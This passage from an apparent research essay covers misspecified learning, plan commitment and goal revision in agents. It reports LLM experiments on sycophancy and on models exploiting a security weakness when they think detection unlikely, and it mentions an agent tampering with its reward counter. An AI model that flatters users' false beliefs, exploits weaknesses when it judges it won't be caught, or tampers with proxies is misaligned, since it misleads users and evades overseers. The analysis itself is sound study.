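*K*(σ, θ) = Σₓ σ(*x*) Σᵧ *Q*(*y*|*x*) log( *Q*(*y*|*x*) / *Q*_θ(*y*|*x*) ).

Here σ(*x*) is how often the agent takes action *x*, *Q*(*y*|*x*) is the true probability that *x* leads to result *y*, and *Q*_θ(*y*|*x*) is the probability according to θ. The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. False predictions about an action the agent never takes add nothing to *K*, so experience does not correct them.

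A strategy σ is a Berk-Nash equilibrium if there is a belief μ about the hypotheses that meets two conditions:

1. The agent takes only actions that have the highest expected utility under μ. In symbols, σ(*x*) > 0 only if *x* maximises E_μ[*u*(*x*, *y*)].
2. The belief gives weight only to the best-fitting hypotheses, so μ(θ) > 0 only if θ minimises *K*(σ, θ).

The agent's belief justifies its behaviour, which produces the data that support the belief. An ordinary Nash equilibrium would require the belief to be correct.

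Esponda and Pouzo prove that if a learner's behaviour settles down, it settles on a Berk-Nash equilibrium, and that at least one always exists, although it may mix several actions. In one of their examples, a monopolist can sell 34 units at $2 or 2 units at $10. True sales lie on the line 42 − 4 × price, but she considers only lines that start between 33 and 40 units and fall by 3 to 3.5 units per dollar. If she always charges $2, the best-fitting line is 40 − 3 × price. It predicts ten sales at $10, which would bring in $100 instead of the $68 she earns at $2, so she raises the price. If she always charges $10, every line that fits predicts more revenue at $2. In the only equilibrium, she charges $2 in 35 periods out of 36 and $10 in the other, and believes that both prices bring in the same revenue.

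### A manager who learns the wrong lesson

An agent's beliefs can become less accurate when it acts on what it has learned. *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack, 2018) shows this for someone who overestimates her own ability and has to learn about something else.

In a simple version of their model, a manager and her colleague each contribute 10 units of output a day. The manager decides how much work to delegate. The ideal amount equals the colleague's ability, and the team loses half a unit of output for each unit she delegates above or below it. She starts by delegating 10, which is the ideal amount. She is certain that her own contribution is 13, so she expects the team to produce 23, but it produces 20.

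To explain the shortfall, she looks for an ability φ that satisfies 13 + φ − 0.5 × |10 − φ| = 20, and finds φ = 8. She therefore delegates less, output falls, and she blames her colleague again. If she waits long enough between changes to learn the average output, her beliefs develop as follows:

| Work delegated | Actual output | Ability she infers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 8 |
| 8 | 19 | 6.7 |
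| 6.7 | 18.3 | 5.8 |
| … | … | … |
| 4 | 17 | 4 |

Her belief stops changing at 4, where she expects an output of 13 + 4 = 17 and gets 17. If she had been unable to change how much she delegated, her belief would have stopped at 8 and output would have stayed at 20.

Higher stakes make the outcome worse. If each unit of error in delegation lost 0.6 units of output instead of 0.5, she would end up believing that her colleague's ability was 2.5, and output would fall to 15.5. She would not notice that something was wrong, because by then she would predict average output correctly. Heidhues and colleagues prove that even with unlimited data, the pattern of her forecasting errors would match what she expects.

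Underconfidence does much less damage. A manager who believes her contribution is 7 first concludes that her colleague is better than he is and delegates too much. The resulting loss of output corrects part of her mistake. She eventually estimates his ability at 12, and output settles at 19, so she loses one unit although she misjudged herself by three.

The downward spiral occurs only if the best action depends differently on the two abilities. If it depended only on their total, the manager's two errors would cancel out and she would act correctly. Heidhues and colleagues also assume that she never revises her opinion of herself. They defend this assumption with psychological evidence that people resist lowering their self-image, and they get the same result for a manager who learns about her ability from biased observations.

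Some laboratory evidence supports the theory. In *Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning*, Götte and Kozakiewicz (2024) report that biased participants formed increasingly mistaken beliefs. Allowing them to experiment and gather new information sometimes made these beliefs worse.

### An assistant that agrees too much

Language models often agree with users who are wrong, a habit called sycophancy. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a misspecified model of what people approve of can sustain this habit.

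Their assistant can either agree with a user's false statement or honestly correct it. Its utility is 1 if the user approves and 0 otherwise. The user approves of agreement with probability *p*S and of honesty with probability *p*H, but the assistant believes that these probabilities must sum to one. So it learns a single number, θ, and expects approval with probability θ if it agrees and 1 − θ if it is honest.

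Under this assumption, two kinds of event count as evidence for a high θ: approval after agreement and disapproval after honesty. The best-fitting θ is simply the share of rounds in which one of these happened. If the assistant agrees in a fraction π of rounds, the first kind makes up π × *p*S of all rounds and the second (1 − π)(1 − *p*H). So

θ\* = π*p*S + (1 − π)(1 − *p*H).

Minimising *K* gives the same answer. The assistant agrees if θ\* is above one half and is honest if it is below.

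Now let *p*S = 0.6 and *p*H = 0.8, so that honesty is the better policy. Then θ\* = 0.2 + 0.4π, which exceeds one half when π is above 0.75, so an assistant that has agreed in more than three quarters of its rounds keeps agreeing. Always agreeing and always being honest are both Berk-Nash equilibria. An assistant that always agrees settles on θ\* = 0.6 and expects honesty to win approval only 40% of the time. One that is always honest settles on θ\* = 0.2, correctly expects 80% approval, and stays honest.

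Which equilibrium the assistant reaches depends on its initial beliefs and on luck. If it starts undecided, does whatever looks better and tosses a coin when its evidence is evenly balanced, it has about a 23% chance of settling permanently on agreeing. Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2022), in *Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning*, prove more generally that for each equilibrium as clear-cut as these two, there are initial beliefs that make it almost certain to be the long-run outcome.

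The model can stay wrong even when the assistant has data on both actions. If the assistant is made to give honest answers in 20% of rounds, its records will show that users approved of four honest answers in five. But θ\* is still 0.52, so it expects only 48% approval for honesty and would still choose to agree. It cannot give the two actions separate approval rates, so its many successful agreements outweigh the evidence about honesty. After 100 agreements with 60 approvals, it would take about 34 honest answers for the assistant to switch to honesty.

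When both approval rates are below one half, the assistant alternates forever between agreement and honesty. With *p*S = 0.3 and *p*H = 0.4, repeated agreement lowers θ\* towards 0.3, so the assistant becomes honest. Repeated honesty then raises θ\* towards 0.6, so the assistant starts agreeing again.

| Approval of agreement | Approval of honesty | Assistant with one number to learn | Assistant that knows both rates |
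|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.3 | agrees | agrees |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | honest | honest |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | either, depending on its history | honest |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | alternates | honest |

Xu and colleagues say that the alternating case has no equilibrium, but this is true only for policies that always take the same action. Esponda and Pouzo's theorem implies that a mixed equilibrium exists, and in it the assistant agrees a third of the time. An assistant that remembers its whole history will keep switching actions, but the proportion of times it agrees will approach one third.

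Xu and colleagues borrow a broader concept from economics, Berk-Nash rationalizability, to cover behaviour that never settles. A set of actions is self-justifying if each action in it is the best choice under some belief that fits data from a mixture of actions in the same set. An action is rationalizable if it belongs to such a set. In the alternating case, data from agreement make honesty look best and data from honesty make agreement look best, so both actions are rationalizable. Xu and colleagues call a system safe only if all its rationalizable actions are safe. By this standard, their assistant is safe only when *p*H is above one half and *p*S is below it.

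### The same goal throughout

The assistant's utility function never changes. It wants approval whether it agrees with users, is honest or alternates between the two. If it kept agreeing, an observer who knew that users preferred honesty might conclude that it valued agreement for its own sake, since agreeing lost it approval. If it alternated, the observer might think it kept changing its mind about what it wanted. Telling such cases from real changes of goal is a separate problem, but here convincing the assistant of the true approval rates would be enough to make it honest.

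In the first row of the table, by contrast, users prefer agreement, and an assistant that knows this will agree. Correcting its world model would not help, because its goal is approval and the people giving approval reward the wrong thing. Misspecification can explain sycophancy only where honesty would have earned more approval.

### Experiments on six language models

Xu and colleagues tested their predictions on Qwen2.5-72B, Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 nano. In the first experiment, a simulated user made a false claim, such as that the earth is flat, and the model chose whether to agree with it or correct it. A program then gave a satisfaction score of 1 or 0 at random, with a fixed probability for each action. The researchers ran ten trials of 50 rounds at each point on a 10 × 10 grid of these probabilities. The prompt included the ten most recent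 rounds, and they measured behaviour in the last fifth of each trial. The two experiments together had more than 30,000 trials and 1.5 million interactions.

The results broadly matched the theory. When the program usually rewarded honesty and seldom rewarded agreement, the typical rate of agreement was close to zero in all six models. In the opposite case, they agreed almost all the time. When both rewards were likely, results varied widely between trials, and some models kept agreeing even though honesty was also likely to be rewarded. When both were unlikely, the models switched between actions most often.

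These patterns do not show that the models' estimates of the two approval rates were constrained to sum to one. The prompt only instructed the models to maximise the score and to check the history for what earned it. Xu and colleagues assume that training had already taught the models to confuse satisfaction with agreement. But a model with separate estimates for the two actions could behave in much the same way, because its history covered only ten rounds. After agreeing ten times in a row, it would have no record of how the program rewarded honesty. If both actions usually failed, it would keep switching between them.

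A sharper test would give the model a history for which the two explanations predict different behavior. Suppose the user approved six of eight agreements and both of two honest answers. An agent that learns only one number would estimate θ at 0.6 and agree. An agent that learns separate estimates, starting with no preference, would answer honestly because it would estimate approval at about 0.70 for agreement and 0.75 for honesty.

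In the second experiment, which concerned risk, the model could either exploit a security weakness, gaining 100 points if it succeeded and losing 100 if caught, or report it for a guaranteed 10 points. Exploiting has the higher expected score if the chance of being caught is below 0.45. The researchers varied this chance from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, again running ten trials of 50 rounds for each value.

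They also used prompts to limit what the models could believe about the risk of being caught. An agent that can't imagine a risk above 10% will settle on 10% however often it is caught. It expects 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 = 80 points from each exploit, but if the real risk is 80%, it loses 60 on average. Models given this limit in an "overconfident" prompt exploited the weakness nearly every time, even when the real risk was 100%. Models with a "pessimistic" prompt, which put the risk above 90%, almost never exploited it, even when there was no risk. A third prompt told the models to estimate the risk from experience but keep the estimate between 10% and 60%. These models exploited the weakness less as the risk rose, but many continued to some extent above 45%.

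The prompts may explain much of this result. The overconfident models were told to "rarely update this belief, even after failures", so they may have been following instructions. The pessimistic prompt also told the models that safety was their highest priority. This changed their goal as well as their belief, and the experiment can't show which of the two changes kept them honest.

### How far the argument reaches

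*Epistemic Traps* is a preprint, and its conclusions go well beyond a model with one parameter. Xu and colleagues argue that safety depends on an agent's prior beliefs rather than on the size of its rewards, and that designers should build agents that cannot hold dangerous beliefs.

Their own equations show that rewards matter too. If the penalty for being caught in the security game were 1,000 points instead of 100, an overconfident agent that had settled on a 10% risk would expect 90 − 100 = −10 points from an exploit. It would report the weakness instead, even though its beliefs would still be wrong. In the sycophancy model, too, rewards alone produce honesty if users approve of honesty more than half the time and of agreement less than half the time.

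The comparison also somewhat overstates the advantage of a correct model, because Xu and colleagues compare their assistant with one that already knows both approval rates. An assistant that merely allowed the rates to be independent could still get stuck if it never tried honesty. But a modest number of honest answers would correct it, whereas the one-number assistant can misread them indefinitely.

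The experiments also differ from the theory in how the model learns. The theory is about training on human ratings, which changes a model's parameters. In the experiments, the parameters stayed fixed and the model adapted only to the last ten rounds in its prompt. Xu and colleagues cite research that treats such adaptation as approximate Bayesian learning. But common training methods directly make highly rated answers more likely, without requiring the model to estimate approval rates. The experiments are therefore weak evidence about how training produces sycophancy.

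Restricting an agent's beliefs replaces one misspecified model with another. The pessimistic agent passed up 100 points even when there was no risk, and because it never tried the action, it could not learn that the action was safe. Restricting beliefs is acceptable if the designer wants the agent never to take the action, but it is a poor way to build an agent that has to judge risks well.

### When an agent would replace its model

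The agents discussed so far never consider that their whole set of hypotheses might be wrong. *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts* (Ba, 2021) gives the agent a rival model to compare with its own. Changing models is disruptive, so the agent switches only if the rival fits the data better by a set margin.

An assistant that always agrees would keep its false model under this rule, because it expects 60% approval and gets 60%. A rival model with the correct rates makes the same prediction for agreement, and the assistant has no data on honesty to distinguish the two. The overconfident manager is in a similar position, since she already predicts average output correctly.

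The assistant that is honest in 20% of rounds is easier to correct. Its model predicts approval rates of 52% and 48%, while the records show 60% and 80%. If it switches to the correct model once that model makes the data 20 times as probable as its current one does, it will switch after about 56 rounds on average. The alternating assistant would take about 73 rounds, so it alternates for ever only if it never considers a better model. The agent must also already be able to express the correct model, which it cannot do if its ontology is too coarse.

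Ba finds that whether a model lasts depends on how accurately it predicts results in equilibrium and how tightly the agent's prior beliefs concentrate around that equilibrium. A wrong model can survive competition with the correct one even when the agent has unlimited data. A simple wrong model with firm priors can be more durable than a complex correct one.

Firm priors help a wrong model compete with a flexible one, because the flexible one has to spread its probability over many possibilities. Suppose the assistant has agreed 100 times and won approval 60 times. One model is certain that the approval rate is 0.6 for agreement and 0.4 for honesty. Another starts by treating every pair of rates as equally likely. The first model makes these data about eight times as probable as the second does, even though it is wrong about honesty.

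An agent could also judge models by the results of acting on them instead of by how well they fit the data. In *Which misspecifications persist?*, Fudenberg and Lanzani (2023) study a population in which each generation learns from the previous one's data, and models that lead to better actions spread. A better-fitting model can fail to spread, because an agent with two errors that cancel out may do worse after correcting one of them.

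Suppose the shop puts the chance of rain at 0.3 when it is really 0.4, and thinks it would serve 150 customers on a wet day if it stocked umbrellas, when it would really serve 100. It expects 52 customers on average from umbrellas and 48 from sunglasses, so it correctly orders umbrellas. If it then corrects the 150 to 100 but leaves the chance of rain at 0.3, it expects only 37 from umbrellas and switches to sunglasses. Its model is now more accurate, but it serves 44 customers on average instead of 46.

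An agent without a rival model can still notice that its own model fits the evidence badly. Lanzani (2025), in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, describes an agent that becomes more cautious as unexplained evidence accumulates and less cautious when its model predicts well. Its behaviour can cycle. In the shop, such an agent might order umbrellas while its forecasts were accurate, switch to sunglasses, the safer choice, after a series of surprises, and return to umbrellas once its confidence recovered. Its goal throughout would be to serve as many customers as possible.

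## When an agent drops a goal or takes up another

The shop's agent can switch from umbrellas to sunglasses overnight because each order covers only one day. Most subgoals take longer. An agent that gives up halfway through negotiating a lease or training a driver loses the work it has done, and deciding whether to give up also takes time. But an agent that never reconsiders may work for months on something that has become pointless. An agent that misses a numerical target can lower it, as Simon's house seller does, but a lease is either signed or not, so an agent negotiating one has to carry on or quit.

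### Plans save thinking

*Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) argues that an agent should commit to plans because thinking takes time. If it compared all its possible actions at every moment, the situation would often change before it had finished. An agent that plans to attend a meeting this afternoon has less to think about. It can concentrate on how to get there, ignore actions that would make it miss the meeting, and assume in its other planning that it will be there.

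Such plans leave details open. An agent can decide to buy a book without deciding how to pay for it. Detailed plans for the distant future are often wasted effort, because the agent can't foresee how the world will have changed by then.

Commitment saves thought only if the agent usually refuses to reopen its plans. But the plans rest on incomplete knowledge, so it must sometimes reopen them. Bratman and colleagues propose this procedure:

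1. The agent thinks of a new option, either while looking for a way to carry out a plan or because something around it has changed.
2. It checks whether the option is compatible with its existing plans. The check has to be quick, or it would save no effort. If the option is compatible, the agent considers it.
3. If the option conflicts with a plan, the agent normally ignores it. It reopens the plan only if the option meets one of a set of override conditions, such as promising a large saving.

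An agent is cautious when it reopens a plan for a conflicting option, and bold when it doesn't.

Bratman and colleagues illustrate this with Rosie, an imaginary robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie has to fix a faulty screen, assumes that the display tube has burnt out, and brings a new one. It arrives and finds that the contrast is turned down. Rosie reconsiders its plan and turns the contrast up, which is so much cheaper than fitting a new tube that the extra thought is worthwhile. In another version, Rosie finds that the old tube is repairable. Repair is slightly better than replacement, but Rosie takes so long to work this out that it would have done better to fit the new tube and move on. In a third version, Rosie notices a spare tube of a different type and ignores it. This is sensible if the spare is worse, or if it is only slightly better and comparing the two would delay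 more important work.

No set of override conditions gets every case right. If tubes are expensive, Rosie should probably reconsider its plan whenever it sees an alternative to replacing one, although some of that thinking will be wasted. Stricter conditions would waste less thought but miss more savings. An agent that reconsidered only when this would lead to a worthwhile change would have to know in advance what it would decide, and then it wouldn't need to deliberate.

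Bratman and colleagues suggest that the agent might eventually adjust its own conditions for reconsidering a plan, making them stricter after too much fruitless thought and looser after too many missed opportunities. Loosening them is harder, since a bold agent, which rarely reconsiders, learns little about the options it ignores.

When an agent gives up a plan because it believes the plan is impossible, it usually keeps the goal behind it. If the library is closed, an agent that wanted to borrow a book can still buy it. If it finds no other way to get the book, it also has to give up its plan to read it today. A false belief about one small step can therefore make an agent abandon a larger plan if it also finds no substitute for that step.

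### Blind, single-minded and open-minded agents

An agent that wants to rely on its plans needs to know when it may drop them. To address this, Cohen and Levesque define a persistent goal in *Intention is choice with commitment*. An agent has a persistent goal if it believes that something is not yet true, wants it to become true, and will keep wanting this at least until it believes that it has succeeded or that success is impossible.

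Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, distinguish three degrees of commitment. (BDI stands for belief, desire and intention.) Write φ for what the agent intends to achieve, BEL for what it believes and GOAL for what it has as a goal. The agent keeps its intention until:

- BEL(φ), if it is blindly committed;
- BEL(φ) or not BEL(φ is still possible), if it is single-minded;
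- BEL(φ) or not GOAL(φ is still possible), if it is open-minded.

All these conditions concern the agent's beliefs and goals, and none requires the beliefs to be true. Suppose the shop's agent is applying for a stall at a street market, as a subgoal of serving more customers. It could form any of three false beliefs:

| False belief | Blind agent | Single-minded agent | Open-minded agent |
|---|---|---|---|
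| It already has the stall | stops | stops | stops |
| The market doesn't accept shops | rejects the belief and continues | stops | stops |
| A stall would bring in no extra customers | continues | continues | stops |

Rao and Georgeff require every agent to believe that whatever it intends is possible, so the blind agent rejects the belief in the second row and can never discover that its task is hopeless. They also assume that no agent keeps an intention forever, and prove that a blindly committed agent will therefore eventually believe it has succeeded. That belief will be false if the market doesn't accept shops.

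Rao and Georgeff prove that a single-minded agent whose beliefs are all true will achieve what it intends if it keeps believing the task is possible until it is done. An open-minded agent with true beliefs will also succeed if it keeps wanting to do the task until then. They concede that real agents often can't have only true beliefs. They also consider the attractive combination of being open-minded about ends and single-minded about means. The shop's agent would then stop applying if it no longer wanted a stall, but would not keep comparing ways to apply.

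The two theories treat doubt differently. If Rao and Georgeff's single-minded agent becomes unsure whether the market accepts shops, it drops the goal, because it no longer believes that a stall is possible. Cohen and Levesque's agent keeps the goal, because it doesn't yet believe that a stall is impossible.

These rules fit goals that an agent can complete. The shop's final goal, to serve as many customers as possible, is never finished, and the agent can always do better or worse at it, so the agent never has reason to drop it as achieved or impossible. If the final goal were instead to open a second shop by June, an agent that wrongly thought this impossible would stop working towards it. But the agent would still prefer a world with a second shop, and would start again if it learned of its mistake in time.

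### Quitting too early

An agent that works with probabilities needs a limit below which it treats a task as impossible. Suppose the shop's agent is 90% confident that the market accepts shops. If it does, the agent expects each application to succeed with a chance of 0.3, independently of the others. If it doesn't, every application will fail. By Bayes' rule, the agent's confidence after *n* failures is

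0.9 × 0.7ⁿ / (0.9 × 0.7ⁿ + 0.1).

The agent quits when its confidence falls below 0.25. The table compares it with an agent that expects a chance of 0.1 for each application.

| Failures | Confidence if it expects 0.3 | Confidence if it expects 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| 9 | 0.27 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.52 |
| 32 | less than 0.01 | 0.24 |

The agent that expects a 0.3 chance of success on each attempt quits after ten failures. If that estimate is right, it abandons 0.7¹⁰, or 3%, of the tasks it could have completed. If the true chance is 0.1, it abandons 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of them. An agent that knew the true chance and used the same limit would quit after 32 failures and abandon 3%.

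The agent's interest in the stall doesn't change. If someone told it the true chance just after it quit, its confidence would rise from 0.20 to 0.76 and it would start applying again.

Whether the agent was wrong to quit depends on the reason for the limit. If the owner wants it to persist with any task that has at least a one in four chance of being possible, the agent quit far too early. But the limit may come from comparing costs and benefits. Suppose a stall is worth $40 and each application costs $3. At a confidence of 0.25, the next application has a 0.25 × 0.3 = 7.5% chance of success, which is worth $3, so applying just breaks even. An agent that knew the true chance was 0.1 would need a confidence of 0.75 to justify another application, and it would quit after 11 failures. It would abandon 31% of feasible tasks, almost as many as the mistaken agent.

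The results are so close because the false belief has two opposite effects. It makes the agent conclude too quickly that the task is impossible, but it also makes each further try look more promising than it is. These effects no longer cancel when the task is more valuable. If the stall is worth $300, the mistaken agent quits after 16 failures and abandons 19% of feasible tasks, while the informed agent quits after 42 and abandons 1%.

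The agent could discover its mistake from the tasks it completes. If each try had a 0.3 chance of success, about 52% of its successes within ten tries would come on the first or second try. With a 0.1 chance, only 29% would. An agent whose world model includes no possibility other than 0.3 would have to attribute the late successes to bad luck, and would keep quitting after ten failures.

An agent that underestimates its chance of success persists too long. If it expects each attempt at a possible task to succeed with probability 0.1 when the true probability is 0.3, and uses the limit of 0.25, it makes 32 attempts at each impossible task when 10 would have been enough.

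### Bold and cautious agents in Tileworld

*Introducing The Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) presents a simulated world for comparing rules for when an agent should reconsider its plans. The agent moves around a grid, avoiding obstacles and filling holes with tiles to earn points. Objects appear and disappear while it works, so a hole may vanish before the agent reaches it. Researchers can adjust both the agent and how fast its world changes. Pollack and Ringuette expected the best rule to depend on the agent's world.

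In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991), Kinny and Georgeff used a simplified Tileworld to compare bold agents, which carried out a whole plan before reconsidering, with cautious agents, which reconsidered at every opportunity. They found that commitment could be an effective strategy, and that an agent's performance also depended on how fast the world changed, how much the agent knew and how reliably its actions worked.

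A simple calculation shows how the speed of change and the time spent thinking together affect an agent's results. Suppose the shop has a delivery robot that takes ten minutes to reach each customer, and customers may cancel at any moment. A bold robot learns of a cancellation only when it arrives. A cautious one stops to check after every minute of travel and, if the customer has cancelled, sets off for another customer ten minutes away. The table gives the average number of successful deliveries in 1,000 minutes.

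| Robot | 1% chance of cancelling each minute | 10% chance of cancelling each minute |
|---|---|---|
| Bold | 90 | 35 |
| Cautious, instant checks | 95 | 54 |
| Cautious, 12-second checks | 79 | 40 |
| Cautious, one-minute checks | 47 | 15 |

If checks take no time, the cautious robot always does better. If checks take 12 seconds, the bold robot does better when customers seldom cancel, and the cautious one does better when they often do. If checks take a minute, the bold robot does better in both cases, even though most of its journeys are wasted when cancellations are common.

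Martha Pollack later repeated and extended Kinny and Georgeff's work in a more complicated Tileworld. The agent now had to watch its fuel, could build stockpiles of tiles, and earned more if a tile's shape matched the hole, so it had more to think about than in the original version, where every task was of the same type. Pollack reports in *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy* that the main experiment combined 14 degrees of commitment with 11 rates of change and ran 51 trials of each combination, or 7,854 in total. Each trial lasted 80,000 clock ticks, where a tick is the time the agent takes to move one unit of distance.

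Agents that committed more strongly to their plans tended to score higher. The most committed agent outscored the least committed one on average at every rate of change, and the difference was statistically significant at all but the slowest and fastest rates. Its advantage grew as the world changed faster, then shrank. Past a certain point, however, increasing commitment no longer helped and reducing it no longer hurt.

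Pollack attributes the peak to two competing effects. In a slow world, few new options come up and the agent has time to consider them, so ignoring them helps little. As the world speeds up, wasted thought does more harm, but so does ignoring a good opportunity, because the agent completes a smaller share of its possible tasks. In the fastest world, both agents failed at nearly everything.

As with the robot with slow checks, the cautious agent did not do better even when the grid changed fast. These results don't show how much commitment would suit an agent with quick checks or a badly wrong world model. Pollack's experiment varied how readily the agent acted on news about the grid, not whether its beliefs about the grid were true.

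### Goal-driven autonomy

Bratman's agent reconsiders a plan when a better option appears, but it has no special procedure for working out why something unexpected happened, or for adopting a new goal because of the answer. *Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation* (Molineaux, Klenk and Aha, 2010) describes an agent with such a procedure. The agent, ARTUE (Autonomous Response to Unexpected Events), can change its goals in the middle of a mission.

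*Self Monitoring Goal Driven Autonomy Agents* adapts an example from their work, in which a naval convoy is delivering equipment when an escort ship detects an unknown vessel. The agent goes through four steps:

1. **Detect a discrepancy.** The agent compares what it observes with what its plan led it to expect. It expected open sea, and there is a vessel.
2. **Explain it.** The agent looks for causes that would account for the observation. The vessel could be a fishing boat that has strayed off course, for instance, or a hostile submarine.
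3. **Form a new goal.** The explanation may call for turning the convoy back, or for holding it in place while an escort identifies the vessel. ARTUE uses rules that its designers wrote for each type of mission.
4. **Rank the goals.** The agent decides whether the new goal should take priority over the delivery. In ARTUE, each goal has an intensity that the designers set in advance.

The agent then plans for whichever goal ranks highest. ARTUE's planner breaks large tasks into smaller ones and predicts events that the agent doesn't cause, such as the movement of a storm.

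Molineaux and colleagues tested ARTUE in the TAO Sandbox, a simulator from the University of Southern California that naval officers use for training (Auslander, Molineaux and colleagues, 2009, *Towards Research on Goal Reasoning with the TAO Sandbox*). ARTUE controlled a Navy ship in three scenarios. In one, it was identifying nearby ships when a submarine attacked, and it took up the goal of finding and destroying the submarine. In another, it was carrying cargo when lightning struck an iceberg and a severe storm arose, and it had to seek shelter and rescue people from a sinking ship. In the third, it hunted a submarine while clearing the mines that the submarine laid. Molineaux and colleagues report that ARTUE performed well and that each of its components contributed.

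In a later study, *Goal-Driven Autonomy for Responding to Unexpected Events in Strategy Simulations*, Klenk, Molineaux and Aha (2013) compared ARTUE with two simpler agents in two strategy simulations. One planned only once, and the other planned again after a surprise but kept its original goal. The study found that ARTUE did better than both in scenarios that required reasoning about unseen objects or offered opportunities outside its mission. Its success with unseen objects is more informative, because an agent whose only goal is to deliver cargo has no reason to rescue sailors, however well it plans, so a test that rewards rescues is bound to favour an agent with a rule for them.

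As that rule shows, the designers had put the rescue goal into ARTUE before it sailed, and the shipwreck only activated it. The goal isn't a subgoal of the mission, because rescuing sailors doesn't help to deliver cargo.

### Acting on a wrong explanation

An agent bases its new goal on its explanation of the discrepancy, so a wrong explanation can lead it to pursue the wrong goal. Suppose the shop's agent expects 50 customers and serves 15. It decides that a rival must have cut prices, so it drops its goal of training a new driver and cuts its own prices instead. In fact, roadworks have closed the street. The price cut brings in nobody, so the next day the agent again serves fewer customers than it expected. It can explain this by assuming that the rival has cut prices again. When the roadworks end and customers return, the agent may conclude that its price cuts worked and never notice its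 mistake.

An agent can avoid part of this problem by checking the reason for its new goal. Dannenhauer, Molineaux and Cox (2019) propose that the agent derive monitors from the explanation that led it to adopt the goal. The shop's agent cut its prices because it believed a rival had done so, so it would watch the rival's price list. If the list hadn't changed, the agent would drop the new goal and could return to training its driver. Similarly, in Cohen and Levesque's theory, an agent may make its commitment conditional and drop the goal once it believes that a specified condition holds.

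Some discrepancies need no response. Kondrakunta and Gogineni give the example of unexpected loud music, which is a problem for a roommate studying for an exam but not for one doing laundry. They point out that research on goal-driven autonomy had not formally settled which anomalies an agent should treat as problems. A very sensitive agent would keep dropping its work to deal with harmless surprises, like a cautious agent in Tileworld that reconsiders after every change.

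The ranking can also go wrong when the explanation is merely uncertain. If the designers give submarine hunting a higher intensity than delivery, an agent that compares only intensities will start hunting even when the unknown vessel is 90% likely to be a fishing boat. Suppose a submarine would destroy a ship worth 80 units, and investigating would prevent that loss but use up 20 units. Investigating is then worthwhile only if the chance of a submarine is above 25%.

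### Can a planner do without goal reasoning?

Comparing expected costs may make separate machinery for choosing goals unnecessary. In *Goal-driven Autonomy Without GDA*, McKenney and Ruml (2023) argue that an agent needs only one fixed goal, to minimise cost, along with a good planner and up-to-date beliefs. (GDA stands for goal-driven autonomy.) They accept that ARTUE did worse without its goal-reasoning component, but consider this weak evidence that agents need one. A petrol engine also stops working without its carburettor, yet fuel injection or an electric motor might be better.

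They tested this idea in a small naval game. A Navy ship protects four cargo ships from one to three submarines on a seven-by-seven grid, and it can detect a submarine only in its own square or a neighbouring one. The agent loses 1 point for each move, 10 if its own ship is damaged and 40 if that ship is lost. For a cargo ship, the penalties are 20 and 80. Before each move, the agent generates 30 possible arrangements of the submarines that fit what it has seen. For every available action, it finds the plan that loses the fewest points over the next few moves in each arrangement, averages those losses, and takes the action with the lowest average.

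Over 200 random worlds, this agent had a lower average cost than ships that stayed still, moved at random, patrolled a fixed route or went to help after an attack. Only an agent that could see every submarine did better. The planner's world model was wrong about the enemy. In the model, each submarine picked a cargo ship at random and pursued it until the ship sank, but in the game, submarines switched to whichever ship they could intercept soonest. McKenney and Ruml did not run ARTUE in the game, so the experiment shows that a planner can manage without goal reasoning, but not that it does better than an agent that uses it.

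The ship also seemed to change its goals. It began patrolling, although nobody had programmed it to. In one run it believed there were no submarines and stayed still to save fuel. Then submarines attacked two cargo ships at once, and the ship revised its beliefs and behaviour. Its cost function stayed the same and only its beliefs changed, though an observer might have said that it had dropped the goal of saving fuel and taken up the goal of defending the convoy.

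A planner of this kind still depends on what its designers thought to include. If its costs don't account for drowning sailors, it will sail past them, just as ARTUE would without a rule for rescuing them. McKenney and Ruml left rescues to future work.

Their ship also had unlimited time to think, because the game stood still until the ship moved. This removes the difficulty that led Bratman and colleagues to recommend commitment. On a real sea, the submarines would keep moving while the ship compared its 30 arrangements, so it would again need a rule for deciding which surprises were worth thinking about.

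## When a new world model no longer contains what the goal refers to

McKenney and Ruml's ship could revise its beliefs freely because its beliefs and its cost function were always about the same ships, submarines and squares on a grid. The cost function could therefore score whatever the ship came to believe. An agent that changes its ontology can lose this match between beliefs and goal. The shop's agent, for instance, can't compare two plans until it has decided what an order from a purchasing program is worth.

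### Which agents face an ontological crisis

Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) describes agents that face this problem because their utility function is defined over the states or objects of their own world model, which they can replace with a better one. One of de Blanc's examples is an agent that knows classical physics and wants to keep a region at a certain temperature. In its model, temperature depends on how atoms move. In quantum physics, atoms are not clearly defined objects, and a quantum model may not include them. If the agent switches to such a model, it can't evaluate any state until it reinterprets its goal.

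An agent can avoid the crisis if its goal concerns only its own inputs, because the set of possible inputs stays the same when the model changes. AIXI, for example, maximises the numbers it receives through its reward channel. The shop's agent could likewise maximise the figure on a sales counter. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the owner cares about customers, and the counter is only a proxy that the agent might tamper with.

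An agent that kept one ontology forever would also avoid the crisis, but de Blanc thinks it would not be very powerful. A programmer who writes a goal by hand needs an ontology she understands, and she may not understand one that the agent has learned from experience. De Blanc therefore considers an agent that starts with a simple ontology, is given a goal defined in that ontology, and later outgrows it.

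### Matching new states to old ones

De Blanc translates each state of the new model into the old one and gives it the value of its translation. He uses models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the world moves to a new state, and the agent receives a signal that depends on that state. For each action *x*, a table *T*ˣ gives the probability of moving from any state to any other. A second table, *A*, gives the probability of each signal in each state. The subscripts 0 and 1 stand for the old and new models.

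The translation φ gives each new state *s* a probability of corresponding to each old state *t*. If *U*₀ is the old utility function, the new one is

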